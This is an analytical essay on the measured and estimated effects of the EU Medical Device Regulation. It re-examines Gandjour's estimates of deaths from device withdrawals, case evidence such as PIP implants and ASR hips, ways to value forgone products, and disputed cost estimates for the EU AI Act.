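In the base case, firms withdraw 15% of devices, which is within the 6–30% range of industry surveys and forecasts. Niche devices provide 10% of all benefit and make up 40% of withdrawals. Alternatives replace 36% of the benefit of niche devices and 70% of the benefit of others. Niche devices therefore contribute 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.64 = 0.0256 to the loss, and other devices contribute 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.162. Multiplying the sum by 15% of 19,000 gives about 535 extra deaths a year.

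| Input or result | Low case | Base case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths that devices avoid each year | 13,000 | 19,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of devices withdrawn | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Niche share of benefit | 6.7% | 10% | 15% |
| Niche share of withdrawals | 30% | 40% | 65% |
| Substitution rate, niche devices | 36% | 36% | 20% |
| Substitution rate, other devices | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| Extra deaths a year, as published | 163 | 535 | 1,589 |
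| Extra deaths a year, recalculated from these inputs | 163 | 535 | 1,812 |

Gandjour treats delays in certification as a one-time loss. By January 2023, about 16% of a large group of old certificates had lapsed. Gandjour assumes that manufacturers had put their most important devices through certification first, so the delayed ones provided only 30–40% of the total benefit. Multiplying the two shares gives a loss of about 5–6% of the benefit during the delay. In the middle case, losing 5.6% of 19,000 avoided deaths a year for 15 months means 1,330 more deaths. The low and high cases, which use delays of 13 and 18 months and lower and higher values for the other inputs, give about 700 and 2,400 more deaths.

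These delay figures are probably too high because the 13 to 18 months measure how long certification takes, and many devices stay on sale during that time under the transition rules. Some certificates probably also lapsed because the manufacturer had already dropped the device, and the model counts those devices again as withdrawals.

To estimate how many deaths the MDR prevents, Gandjour assumes that devices kill 300 to 2,500 people a year in Germany and that the MDR prevents three-quarters of these deaths, or 225 to 1,875 a year. The range of 300 to 2,500 is based on British and American reports scaled to the German population.

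Finally, Gandjour ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each of the 1,000 runs drew one value for the deaths that safer devices prevent and one for the deaths that withdrawals cause. In about 28% of runs, withdrawals caused more deaths than safer devices prevented.

### Errors in the published figures

The inputs for the high case give 1,812 extra deaths, but the paper reports 1,589. The published number would be right if alternatives replaced 55% of the benefit of other devices, but the paper states 45%. The abstract gives a third figure, 1,884, for the top of the range. It also gives a one-time toll from delays of up to 4,200 deaths, while the highest figure in the text is 2,400. The delay formula gives exactly 4,200 if the delayed devices provide 70% of the benefit instead of 40%, so the abstract may date from an earlier version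 of the model.

The paper also misstates the break-even point. According to the paper, the MDR must prevent at least 515 deaths a year to offset the effect of withdrawals, but its own base case gives 535. Its other break-even figures imply a central safety gain of about 1,050 deaths prevented a year, the midpoint of 225 and 1,875. Subtracting 535 from 1,050 gives 515, so the paper seems to have reported the net benefit as the break-even point.

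A more serious flaw than these slips is that the formula understates withdrawal rates. Suppose that Germany has 1,000 types of device, 100 of them niche, and firms withdraw 15% of all devices. If 40% of the 150 withdrawn devices are niche, firms have withdrawn 60 of the 100 niche devices and 90 of the other 900. The withdrawal rate is therefore 60% for niche devices and 10% for the rest. The formula instead multiplies 15% by 40% to get 6% for niche devices, and 15% by 60% to get 9% for the rest. Both rates are below 15%, which should be their weighted average.

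With the correct rates, the loss of niche devices causes about 730 extra deaths a year instead of 73, and the loss of other devices about 510 instead of 460. The total is about 1,240, more than twice the published 535. It also exceeds the central safety gain of 1,050, so with these rates the MDR causes more deaths than it prevents.

The paper doesn't report what share of all devices are niche, so this correction assumes 10%. If the share is 20%, the corrected figure is about 940, and it is at least about 900 at any share. In the high case, withdrawn niche devices would be 19.5% of all devices, so the niche share must be at least 19.5%. At 20%, the corrected high case is about 4,460 deaths a year.

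### Why the corrected figure may still be too high

Even with the formula corrected, 1,240 is not a good estimate, because the model assumes that the withdrawn devices in each group are as valuable as the ones that stay. Firms have an incentive to keep their best sellers, and those surveyed said they withdrew devices mostly because of low revenue or sales.

In Grennan and Town's study, the 81% of European stent models that never reached the United States accounted for only 23% of use. If the devices that firms withdrew because of the MDR were used equally little, the corrected estimate would fall from 1,240 deaths to about 350.

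Gandjour assumes that delayed devices provide only 30–40% of the benefit, but makes no such allowance for withdrawals. Applying the 35% midpoint to withdrawals as well would reduce the corrected estimate to about 435 deaths a year.

Correcting the substitution rates has the opposite effect. Gandjour gives ranges of 20–36% for niche devices and 45–70% for others and describes the central assumptions as midpoints, but the base case uses the top of both ranges. Using the actual midpoints, 28% and 57.5%, raises the corrected estimate from 1,240 to about 1,550.

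| Version of the base case | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|
| As Gandjour published it | 535 |
| With corrected withdrawal rates | 1,240 |
| Corrected, with mid-range substitution rates | 1,550 |
| Corrected, with the 35% allowance for less important devices | 435 |
| With all three changes | 540 |

The 535 is Gandjour's own result, and the other four are recalculations. Making all three changes gives almost the published number again, but only because the errors happen to cancel out. Each change is about as defensible as the others, and the range from 435 to 1,550 does not include uncertainty about the 19,000 or the 15%.

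The evidence for the substitution rates is thin. The 36% comes from DIHK's 2023 survey and is the share of discontinued devices that alternatives can fully replace, not the share of benefit that patients keep. If alternatives fully replace 36 of 100 devices and provide half the benefit of the other 64, patients keep 68% of the benefit. The 70% assumed for ordinary devices is therefore plausible, but the survey does not establish it.

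A fixed rate also ignores the effect of several similar devices disappearing together. Suppose two catheters can each replace 95% of the other's benefit. If one maker withdraws, patients lose 5% of that catheter's benefit, but if both withdraw, patients lose the full benefit of both. Both are much more likely to withdraw under a rule that covers every manufacturer at once than in an ordinary year.

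The model also treats a death at any age as the same loss. A newborn saved with a heart catheter may live another 80 years, while in the study Gandjour relies on, about 6% of patients with an implanted defibrillator die each year. Counting years of life instead of deaths would give more weight to children's devices, which are among the hardest to replace.

### The assumed safety gain

The safety gain determines whether the model shows a net benefit or a net harm, but it is the least certain part. Gandjour cites no study that measured how many deaths the MDR has prevented. The 75% is Gandjour's assumption, meant to allow for risks that stricter certification cannot remove, such as mistakes in using a device. At the low end of the resulting range, 225 deaths prevented a year, even the published 535 extra deaths would mean that the MDR causes 310 more deaths a year than it prevents. At the high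 end, 1,875, it would prevent 1,340 more than it causes.

The timing is also unfavourable to the MDR in its first years. Legacy devices, which have not passed the stricter checks, can stay on sale until the transition ends, but manufacturers began withdrawing products earlier, as they decided which were worth certifying again. On the model's central figures, the MDR gains 515 lives a year, so it would take about two and a half years at full effect to make up for the 1,330 deaths from delays.

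The 28% probability of net harm depends on the same assumptions. It is the share of random draws, from ranges that Gandjour chose, in which harm exceeded benefit. Recalculating it from the published low, central and high values gives about 27%, which confirms the arithmetic. Replacing only the central and high figures for withdrawals with the 1,240 and 1,812 above raises the probability to about half. Neither result includes the deaths from delays.

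The model may also understate the MDR's benefits, because it counts only deaths that devices cause. Stricter trials show doctors which devices work best, as Grennan and Town found for stents. In the 2020 version of their paper, Europe's gain from more testing is 3–7%, slightly less than in the 2015 draft. They find that trials would ideally run 16 to 17 months or more beyond the old European requirements. In a summary on an LSE blog, they call the EU's stricter clinical requirements "a step in the right direction", at least for stents, and urge care in applying the result to other devices.

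### Measuring the loss in money

Gandjour's model includes only survival benefits and omits devices that never launched. Economists use a broader measure, consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. If a rule keeps a product off the market, users lose all of that surplus.

In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested treating a missing product as if it were on sale at a price so high that nobody would buy it. Economists call the lowest such price the virtual price. The surplus from a new product is the gain to consumers when the price falls from the virtual price to the actual one. If demand rises in a straight line as the price falls, the surplus is half the difference between the two prices, multiplied by the quantity sold.

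Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, applied the idea to voice mail. In 1981 the American telephone company AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to offer the service. The FCC refused to let AT&T combine it with ordinary telephone service, and a court judgment then barred the local telephone companies from offering it until 1988. They began selling it in 1990, and Hausman estimates that they would otherwise have done so five to seven years earlier.

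By 1996 the service had about 16 million subscribers, and the average price was about $8 a month. From differences in price and demand between 18 states, Hausman estimated that demand would fall to zero at about $13 if the demand curve were a straight line. The subscriber who valued the service most therefore gained $5 a month and the one who valued it least gained almost nothing, for an average of $2.50. Across 16 million subscribers, that is $480 million a year. With a curved demand line, which allows some people to value the service very highly, the estimate was $1.27 billion, and another version gave $2.1 billion.

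Mobile phones were worth far more. Hausman puts their value to American consumers at between $24 billion and $50 billion a year, and blames the FCC's indecision for a delay of seven to ten years. If phones would have cost 50% more in 1983 than they did in 1994, consumers lost $33.5 billion from the delay in 1983 alone, or $16.7 billion if demand would also have been half as great. Both figures assume a generous number of users, given how much cruder chips and phones were in 1983. Hausman had testified for local telephone companies in another FCC case.

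In a comment published with the paper, the economist Ariel Pakes agreed that the losses were large but doubted the method. Estimating surplus requires adding up demand at prices nobody has observed, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the demand curve. Pakes trusted the lower estimate for voice mail mainly because he found it easy to believe that the keenest user would value the service at $5 more than its price. He also criticised Hausman for not asking whether the delays had brought any benefits.

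Later work confirms that the estimated gains depend heavily on the assumed shape of the demand curve. In *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, Diewert and Feenstra (2019) applied two common demand models to the same sales data on frozen juice. One model gave gains from new products about five times as large as the other.

Even a minor new variety can have measurable value. Hausman's *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* estimates that the virtual price of Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a new version of an existing breakfast cereal, is about twice its actual price. Allowing for imperfect competition between cereal makers reduces the estimated gain to consumers by 15%.

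For medical devices, the method has one clear advantage over Gandjour's, which is that it needs no separate guess about substitution. Buyers who have good alternatives stop buying a product as soon as it becomes slightly more expensive, so the virtual price is close to the actual price and the surplus is small. But estimates made while the alternatives were on sale would not include the much larger loss when they disappear too. Hausman acknowledges that the calculation becomes much more complicated when older products leave the market.

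Prices are also a weaker guide to value in medicine. Hospitals and insurers usually pay for devices, so demand reflects what doctors prefer and what budgets allow, not how much a parent would pay to save a child. Grennan and Town partly addressed this problem by modelling how doctors choose between stents based on expected results and risk. They found that the surplus from stents in Europe grew by 10% between 2004 and 2013 because doctors had more stents to choose from, not because new stents were better on average. A wide choice therefore has value even if most of the products are unremarkable.

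A more basic limit is that this kind of estimate requires sales data. As Pakes pointed out, a regulator can use it to value a delay only after the product has launched. Another approach uses sales of similar products to value a product's characteristics, such as size or battery life. It can sometimes produce an estimate before launch, but Pakes said this is often difficult.

### Why a few products can account for most of the loss

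A modest cost can prevent a much larger benefit, because a manufacturer collects only part of what its product is worth. Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, illustrates this with a bridge, an example that the French engineer Jules Dupuit analysed in 1844. A builder who charges every user the same toll earns less than the bridge is worth to them. If a tax pushes the builder's earnings below the cost of construction, nobody builds the bridge, and users lose all the value they would have gained beyond the toll.

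The same can happen with a medical device. Suppose a catheter earns its maker 1.1 million euros over its life and costs 1 million to develop and certify, which leaves a profit of 100,000 euros. If demand is a straight line and each extra catheter costs almost nothing to make, users' surplus is half the revenue, or 550,000 euros. A new requirement that costs 150,000 euros turns the maker's profit into a loss, so the maker drops the catheter. Users and the maker together lose 650,000 euros, more than four times the cost of the requirement.

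Romer calculated how large such losses could be for a developing country that puts a 10% tariff on imported machines. If foreign firms keep supplying every type of machine, the tariff reduces national income by 1%. If the tariff keeps some firms out of the market, it reduces income by about 20%. Romer presents this as an example, not a general proof, and warns that one of the numbers he chose exaggerates the losses. The model also assumes that every type of machine is equally useful, so the loss rises directly with the number of missing types.

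Some products are far more useful than others. By Hausman's estimates, mobile phones were worth about 40 to 50 times as much to consumers as voice mail. The FCC delayed both, and a count of delayed services would have treated them as equal.

Firms also cannot reliably predict which products will be important. In the early 1980s, AT&T predicted that the United States would have about 1 million mobile phone subscribers in 1999. The country had 42 million by the end of 1996.

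This unpredictability makes withdrawals different from cancelled launches. A firm that withdraws products knows what they have been earning and will normally drop the weakest sellers, while a firm that cancels a launch has to guess how well the product would have sold. After the GDPR, the number of new apps in the Google Play Store halved. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year of launch fell nearly as much, so the missing apps included future successes as well as failures. They estimate that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce consumer surplus by 32%, although their model does not put a value on the privacy that users gained.

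Device makers may be better than app developers at predicting success, since laboratory tests and early trials give them some warning. But the same logic applies to any device whose value becomes clear only in use. Suppose, for illustration, that the MDR removes 200 minor devices from Germany. Each has 500 users a year and prevents one death per 1,000 users, and alternatives replace 70% of the benefit. The withdrawals then cause 30 extra deaths a year. Suppose the MDR also delays one new device by a year, and that this device would have saved 1,658 lives in that year, the number Gandjour credits to external defibrillators. The delay causes about as many deaths as the withdrawals would in 55 years. Even if there is only a 1-in-50 chance that the rule delays such a device, the expected loss is 33 deaths, slightly more than the withdrawals cause in a year.

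A firm that knew it had a breakthrough device would pay for a million-euro application, since sales would repay the cost many times over. The breakthroughs most at risk are those whose makers underestimate them, as AT&T did with the mobile phone, or cannot raise the money to find out what they are worth.

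## Measuring the harms a rule prevents

Prevented harm is as hard to observe as a forgone benefit. If the MDR stops a faulty hip implant from reaching the market, patients get a different implant and never learn what they avoided. For this reason Gandjour's model of German deaths had to assume how many the MDR prevents. The alternative matters here too, because the other implant can also fail:

harm prevented = users × (harm per user − harm per user from the alternative)

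The most direct evidence comes from harmful products that the old rules let through. The European Commission names three that exposed weaknesses in the Directives: a French brand of breast implant, certain metal-on-metal hip joints and certain surgical meshes.

### Breast implants, hips and mesh

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was approved to fill its breast implants with medical-grade gel but used industrial silicone for years. Inspectors visited the factory in March 2010, after a surgeon raised concerns and incident reports increased, and the French regulator suspended sales within two weeks. SCENIHR (2013), a scientific committee that advised the European Commission, estimated that about 400,000 women worldwide had these implants.

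ANSM's *PIP Breast Implants* (2013) contains the most detailed count of harm. The regulator estimated from sales that 30,000 women in France had the implants when the ban began. By the end of 2012, surgeons had removed PIP implants from 14,990 women, and 5,048 women had experienced at least one implant failure, such as a rupture or a leak.

Neither figure exactly measures the harm that a better rule would have prevented. The fraud led 10,900 women to have their implants removed as a precaution, and 8,641 of them turned out to have nothing wrong. Other makes of implant also rupture, so some of the 5,048 would have had a failure anyway. SCENIHR's *Safety of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) Silicone Breast Implants (2013 update)* (2014) found that PIP implants ruptured far more often than others, and sooner. But it found no reliable evidence that a ruptured PIP implant was more dangerous than any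 other ruptured implant, and no link with cancer.

PIP had obtained its CE mark in 2000 through the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, according to the PIP Expert Group's British review, *Poly Implant Prostheses (PIP) Breast Implants*. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the wrong silicone. The EU's highest court ruled that the Directives gave notified bodies no general duty to inspect without warning, examine devices or check business records, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017). They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply with the rules.

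A clinical trial would probably not have exposed PIP, because a company willing to swap the gel could have used the approved gel in the trial. The fraud is an argument for surprise inspections, which some notified bodies already carried out under the Directives. It is a much weaker argument for the MDR's clinical evidence requirements, which industry representatives call one of the main causes of the regulation's cost.

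The hip failure is closer to what those requirements are meant to prevent. In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched the ASR, a hip joint in which metal moves against metal. Wear released metal particles that could damage surrounding tissue. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) explains that the ASR entered the European market on the claim that it was equivalent to an existing implant. About 93,000 patients had received one by the time DePuy withdrew it worldwide in August 2010, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

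Comparing the ASR with other implants gives an estimate of the extra harm. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian data for the resurfacing version of the ASR, which preserves more of the thigh bone. Within five years, 10.9% of these hips needed repeat surgery, compared with 4% of other resurfacing hips. Applying that gap to all 93,000 patients gives about 6,400 extra operations. This estimate is rough because many of the patients had the other version, a total hip replacement.

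The American rules would have prevented part of this harm. The FDA did not approve the resurfacing version, but the total hip replacement was sold in the United States and also failed in large numbers. In late 2013 Johnson & Johnson offered about 8,000 American claimants a settlement worth an estimated $2.47 billion.

The third product, mesh, is a synthetic net that surgeons implant to support pelvic organs. The Commission traces the safety problems with all three products to several causes, including too little clinical data on some devices, weak oversight of notified bodies and poor reporting by manufacturers. It does not say how many women were harmed by mesh. Estimating the preventable harm would also require figures for women who had similar surgery without mesh.

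Smaller failures may have gone unnoticed. Under the Directives, nobody compiled safety statistics for the whole EU, and regulators took no action on most incidents, often because they lacked the staff to investigate.

### Devices that Europe approved first

Scandals are a poor guide to how often the old rules let faulty devices through. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, then searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

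Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjustment for differences such as device type and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, partly because so few US-first devices had an alert or recall. For recalls alone, the rate was 4.6 times as high, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*. At the unadjusted US-first rate, about 33 of the 232 EU-first devices would have had an alert or recall, 29 fewer than did.

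Devices on sale for longer have had more time for faults to appear. The researchers accounted for this with a Cox model, which compares devices at the same length of time after approval, so a longer time on sale does not by itself explain the gap.

A stronger version of the objection is that faults tend to appear in the first patients to use a new device, wherever they live. If a device reached American patients first, its maker may have fixed the early problems before European surgeons used it. Part of the 2.9 may therefore reflect the order of launch rather than the quality of the checks. Europeans would still have been harmed, but a stricter European rule might have moved some of that harm to other countries instead of preventing it. The rule would reduce total harm if it led companies to find the faults in a trial with a few hundred patients rather than in ordinary use.

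The two groups also differ because 103 of the 232 "EU-first" devices had not received American approval. Some may have been weak products that their makers never expected to get past the FDA. This affects the adjusted figure less than the simple comparison of 27% with 14%, because the statistical model included a separate term for devices approved only in the EU.

An alert is also not the same as an injury. In TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, Hwang cites research by Grennan and colleagues and says that European doctors hardly use a new device until its trial results appear. If so, many alerts about early devices concerned few patients. Low use also makes faults less likely to be discovered, so the alert rate could understate how many of these devices were defective.

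The lower American rate came with a wait, about three years for devices that took the FDA's strictest route. The study is good evidence that the old European rules let through more devices that later needed a warning, but weak evidence about how many people those devices hurt. The MDR also does not copy the American system, so its effect on the rate could be much smaller than the gap between the two markets.

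### What regulators have counted under the MDR

The Commission's evaluation of December 2025 gives the main official figures on safety under the new rules. Between 2022 and 2024, manufacturers' reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20%. Reports of field safety corrective actions, such as recalls and repairs, rose by about 1%. National authorities have checked more than eight times as many product samples since the new rules began to apply, although the number of on-site inspections has not changed. The Commission knows of no major safety crisis under the new rules, and it has no estimate of how many incidents the rules have prevented.

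The rise in incident reports could be good or bad news, because the number depends on three things:

reports = devices in use × serious incidents per device × share of incidents reported

Suppose that 1,000 serious incidents happen in a year and manufacturers report 10% of them, or 100. If the MDR then reduces incidents to 800 but raises the reporting rate to 15%, authorities receive 120 reports, 20% more than before, even though incidents have fallen by 20%. A 20% rise in incidents with no change in the reporting rate would also produce 120 reports.

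The PIP case shows how much reporting can vary for the same product. The PIP Expert Group had 478 incident reports for some 40,000 British women, about 1%. In France, 17% of women with PIP implants had a recorded failure, partly because French surgeons were removing implants as a precaution and finding unnoticed failures. In November 2011, the French regulator learned that a woman with PIP implants had died of a rare lymphoma. Many reports about past problems followed, although the implants had been off the market for more than a year and France's cancer institute found no extra risk of the disease.

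The number of official warnings can also rise without any sign that devices have become worse. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes a study of Britain in which manufacturers' safety notices increased from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. The same problem affects hospitalisation reports in Rogers's study of American deregulation.

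If incident reports rose by 20% and corrective actions by 1%, the number of actions per report fell by about 16%. That could mean that manufacturers have started to report less serious events, or that nobody has time to investigate the extra reports. Only 15% of the 170 manufacturers that answered a Commission question said they were submitting more incident reports than under the Directives. The Commission suggests that a few firms may account for much of the rise, or that firms and authorities count reports differently.

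Most devices in use are still legacy devices, so even a reliable fall in injuries would not yet be evidence that the MDR's stricter checks before sale prevent harm. For now, the figures are better evidence that authorities are scrutinizing devices more closely than that patients are safer.

### How much a quiet period proves

The lack of a major crisis is weak evidence as well, because such crises are rare. Suppose that under the old rules a failure on the scale of PIP would happen at random about once a decade. The chance of seeing none in a given period is:

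chance of no failure = e^(−failures per year × years)

The MDR has applied for about 5.5 years. The chance of no failure in that time is 58% if the MDR has had no effect and 76% if it has halved the risk. Seeing no failure is therefore 1.3 times as probable if the MDR has halved the risk as if it has done nothing (a likelihood ratio of 76/58). Someone who began with even odds between these two possibilities should now think it 57% likely that the MDR halves the risk.

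Reaching a likelihood ratio of 10, a common threshold for strong evidence, would take about 46 years without a failure. The table shows how this time depends on the assumed failure rate under the old rules.

| Failures under the old rules | Chance of 5.5 quiet years if the MDR does nothing | Chance if it halves the risk | Likelihood ratio | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
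| One in 20 years | 76% | 87% | 1.1 | 92 |
| One in 10 years | 58% | 76% | 1.3 | 46 |
| Three in 10 years | 19% | 44% | 2.3 | 15 |

The last row is relevant because the PIP, hip and mesh problems all became public at about the same time. But three cases in one period are too few to establish a rate. AI catastrophes have no past rate, so for them the first column would be a guess.

The 46-year estimate is also optimistic because it assumes no failures. Even with the risk halved, a failure would occur about every 20 years, so the chance of 46 years without one is only 10%. Each failure would cut the likelihood ratio in half. Allowing for failures, the likelihood ratio for a rule that does halve the risk would take about 150 years on average to reach 10.

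Device failures also take years to come to light. PIP sold its silicone implants from 2001, and inspectors did not catch it until 2010. The ASR was on sale for four years before anyone published a warning and for seven before DePuy withdrew it worldwide. A crisis that came to light between 2021 and 2026 would therefore probably have involved a device approved under the Directives. The lack of a crisis in those years may owe more to the EU's tightening of the old rules in 2013, or to luck, than to the MDR.

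### Faster measures

Researchers can learn more quickly from events that happen often. Joint registries record implants and repeat operations, which are common enough to compare. Within five years, 10.9% of ASR hips needed a repeat operation, compared with 4% of similar hips. At those rates, a study with about 220 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A registry can detect a bad product early, but patients benefit only if somebody acts on the warning. Australia's registry was the first to flag the ASR, in 2007. DePuy withdrew the implant there at the end of 2009 and everywhere else in August 2010. The registry for England and Wales reported in 2009 that 7.5% of ASR resurfacing hips had needed repeat surgery within three years, more than twice the British benchmark. Wienroth and colleagues argue that the British regulator could have stopped surgeons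 using the implant at that point.

*Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* (Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) estimates the benefits of Australia's registry up to mid-2022 at 434 million Australian dollars and its cost at 42 million. It uses a difference-in-differences study of countries with and without registries to estimate how many repeat operations Australia would have had without one. The result depends heavily on the estimated effect on repeat operations, and one co-author is affiliated with the registry. Only 24 million dollars of the benefit came from recalled implants. Most of it came from avoiding repeat operations, perhaps because surgeons switched to better implants without waiting for a recall.

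A registry causes almost no forgone benefits because it keeps nothing off the market, but it can detect a fault only after patients have the implant. Registry records could still help researchers measure both the harm the MDR prevented and the benefits patients lost. Researchers could compare the past results of hip implants that manufacturers withdrew with the results of those they recertified. If the withdrawn implants had needed more repeat surgery, the MDR would have removed worse products. If they had done just as well, patients would have lost good ones. Few other products have such records. Even for high-risk devices in the United States, outcome data exist only for a small minority, according to *From Registry to Reality*.

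Recalls cover far more types of device, but comparing recall rates by approval route can be misleading. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that the FDA allowed onto the market between 2008 and 2017. Devices that went through the strictest review had 2.7 times the recall rate of those that took the simpler route, and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls, because the FDA reserves the strictest review for riskier products, such as pacemakers. Earlier studies found the opposite, in part because they looked only at recalled devices, 97% of which had taken the simpler route because nearly all devices do.

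A fairer test compares devices within the same route. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35% had had a serious recall, a median of 2.6 years after approval. The main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. Most features of a device and its trials did not predict a recall, but one exception supports stricter evidence rules. Among devices tested without a control group, 33% had a recall of the most serious kind, compared with 6% of those tested with one.

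Review time is another possible measure. *Longer Review Times Associated With Fewer Adverse Events* (Mezher, 2017) reports on a study in which high-risk American heart devices that spent longer under review later had fewer reports of harm. The link may not be causal, since devices that take longer to review may differ in other ways. Changes after approval matter too. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall, so a study that considers only the first approval will miss part of what regulators can influence.

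Near misses, which are faults that could have hurt somebody but did not, are more frequent than injuries. The MDR's definition of a serious incident already includes events that might have led to death or serious harm. But counts of reported near misses, like those of other incidents, rise when people become more willing to report.

Random product checks avoid this problem because the authority chooses what to test. If the share of samples with a dangerous defect fell from 4% to 2%, about 1,100 samples in each period would be enough to detect the change. Authorities would have to choose the samples the same way each time, since testing only suspicious products would raise the measured defect rate. Even then, nobody knows whether halving the share of defective samples would halve the risk of another scandal like PIP, because a company that commits fraud may make sure inspectors see only its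 good products.

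## What is known about the costs of AI rules

The MDR has applied for more than five years, and researchers still cannot say how many devices it removed from the market. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started to apply, so any loss they have caused comes from companies acting in advance. Most of the evidence on AI rules therefore comes from forecasts or from other laws, such as the GDPR.

### Where the AI Act's deadlines stand

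The EU planned to apply most of the high-risk duties from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late and compliance was becoming more burdensome than expected.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
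| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, lending and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities |

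The Act is more lenient toward existing products than the MDR. A high-risk system that is already on sale when the duties begin can stay on sale without a new assessment, unless its provider significantly changes the design. Only systems meant for public authorities must comply by a fixed date whether or not their design changes. A wave of withdrawals like the one that followed the MDR is therefore less likely. But the exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid redesigning the product. Launches may rise in 2027 and fall in 2028 even if the total over several years stays the same, and some users may be left with an outdated version.

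### AI medical devices fall under both laws

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains how the AI Act overlaps with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). An AI medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it, which usually means the device is in class IIa or higher. The MDR normally puts software in at least class IIa if doctors use its output to diagnose or treat patients. AI software of this kind will have to meet both laws' requirements, although a notified body can check them in a single procedure.

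In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the AI Act, so that the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. In July 2026 lawmakers chose a narrower solution, which requires the Commission to decide by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because medical device law already gives equivalent protection. The original proposal could still return as part of the MDR reform.

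That leaves manufacturers one year between the decision and the deadline. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey, more than half of manufacturers said that certification takes over 18 months from signing the contract. If a device's certificate arrived before August 2028, the AI Act would not apply to the device until its next redesign. A firm that signs in early 2027 cannot know whether its certificate will arrive in time, or which duties would apply if it came later.

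Sources disagree about how much the second law adds. COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment, predicted that the draft Act would raise compliance costs by 30–40% on top of the MDR's, and that European patients would get AI devices "3 times later" than Americans. That multiple is hard to interpret without a starting figure in months. Stephen Gilbert, who co-wrote the article by Freyer and colleagues, told Clinical Trials Arena that for firms already preparing AI software for the MDR, the Act is "more of the same" with more emphasis on data transparency. But the article lists the overlap between the two laws among the causes of higher costs and longer reviews. Another of its co-authors works for the device maker Philips.

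### Two totals from one cost study

The two best-known estimates of the AI Act's cost differ about tenfold, although both come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the Commission. They estimated the working time needed to meet the draft Act's five main requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight. For a typical AI system worth about 170,000 euros, a firm with none of these measures in place would spend about 29,000 euros, or 17% of the system's value. A quality management system and outside checks would cost extra.

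*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller's report for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, used these figures to put the cost at 10.9 billion euros a year by 2025. Dividing the annual and five-year costs by 17% gives the implied spending on AI, about 64 billion euros in 2025 and 182 billion over the five years.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) argues that the Center probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. The CEPS study assumed that these were 10% of the total, and the Commission expected 5–15%. The 17% also assumes that a firm does not already meet any of the requirements, which is rarely true because most developers test their systems for accuracy anyway. The following table applies these corrections to the Center's totals.

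| Assumption | Cost in 2025 | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All AI spending bears the 17% (the Center) | €10.9 billion | €31 billion |
| 15% of spending bears it | €1.6 billion | €4.7 billion |
| 10% of spending bears it | €1.1 billion | €3.1 billion |
| 5% of spending bears it | €0.5 billion | €1.6 billion |
| 10% bears it, and firms already meet a third of the requirements (illustrative) | €0.7 billion | €2.1 billion |

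The cost estimates also depend on the base used to scale them. The CEPS study scaled its costs with the value of the whole AI market, and the consultants Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act*, also ran the calculation with research and development spending. If that spending were a fifth of the market's value, every figure in the table would be 80% lower.

CEPS is right about the Center's main error, which was to apply the high-risk cost to all AI systems even though the Center itself had divided them into prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk. Both sides had interests at stake. Haataja and Bryson, who reviewed the cost estimates, call the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist", while CEPS was defending work it had done for the institution proposing the law. The 10% share of high-risk systems was an assumption, and nobody has since counted such systems to check it.

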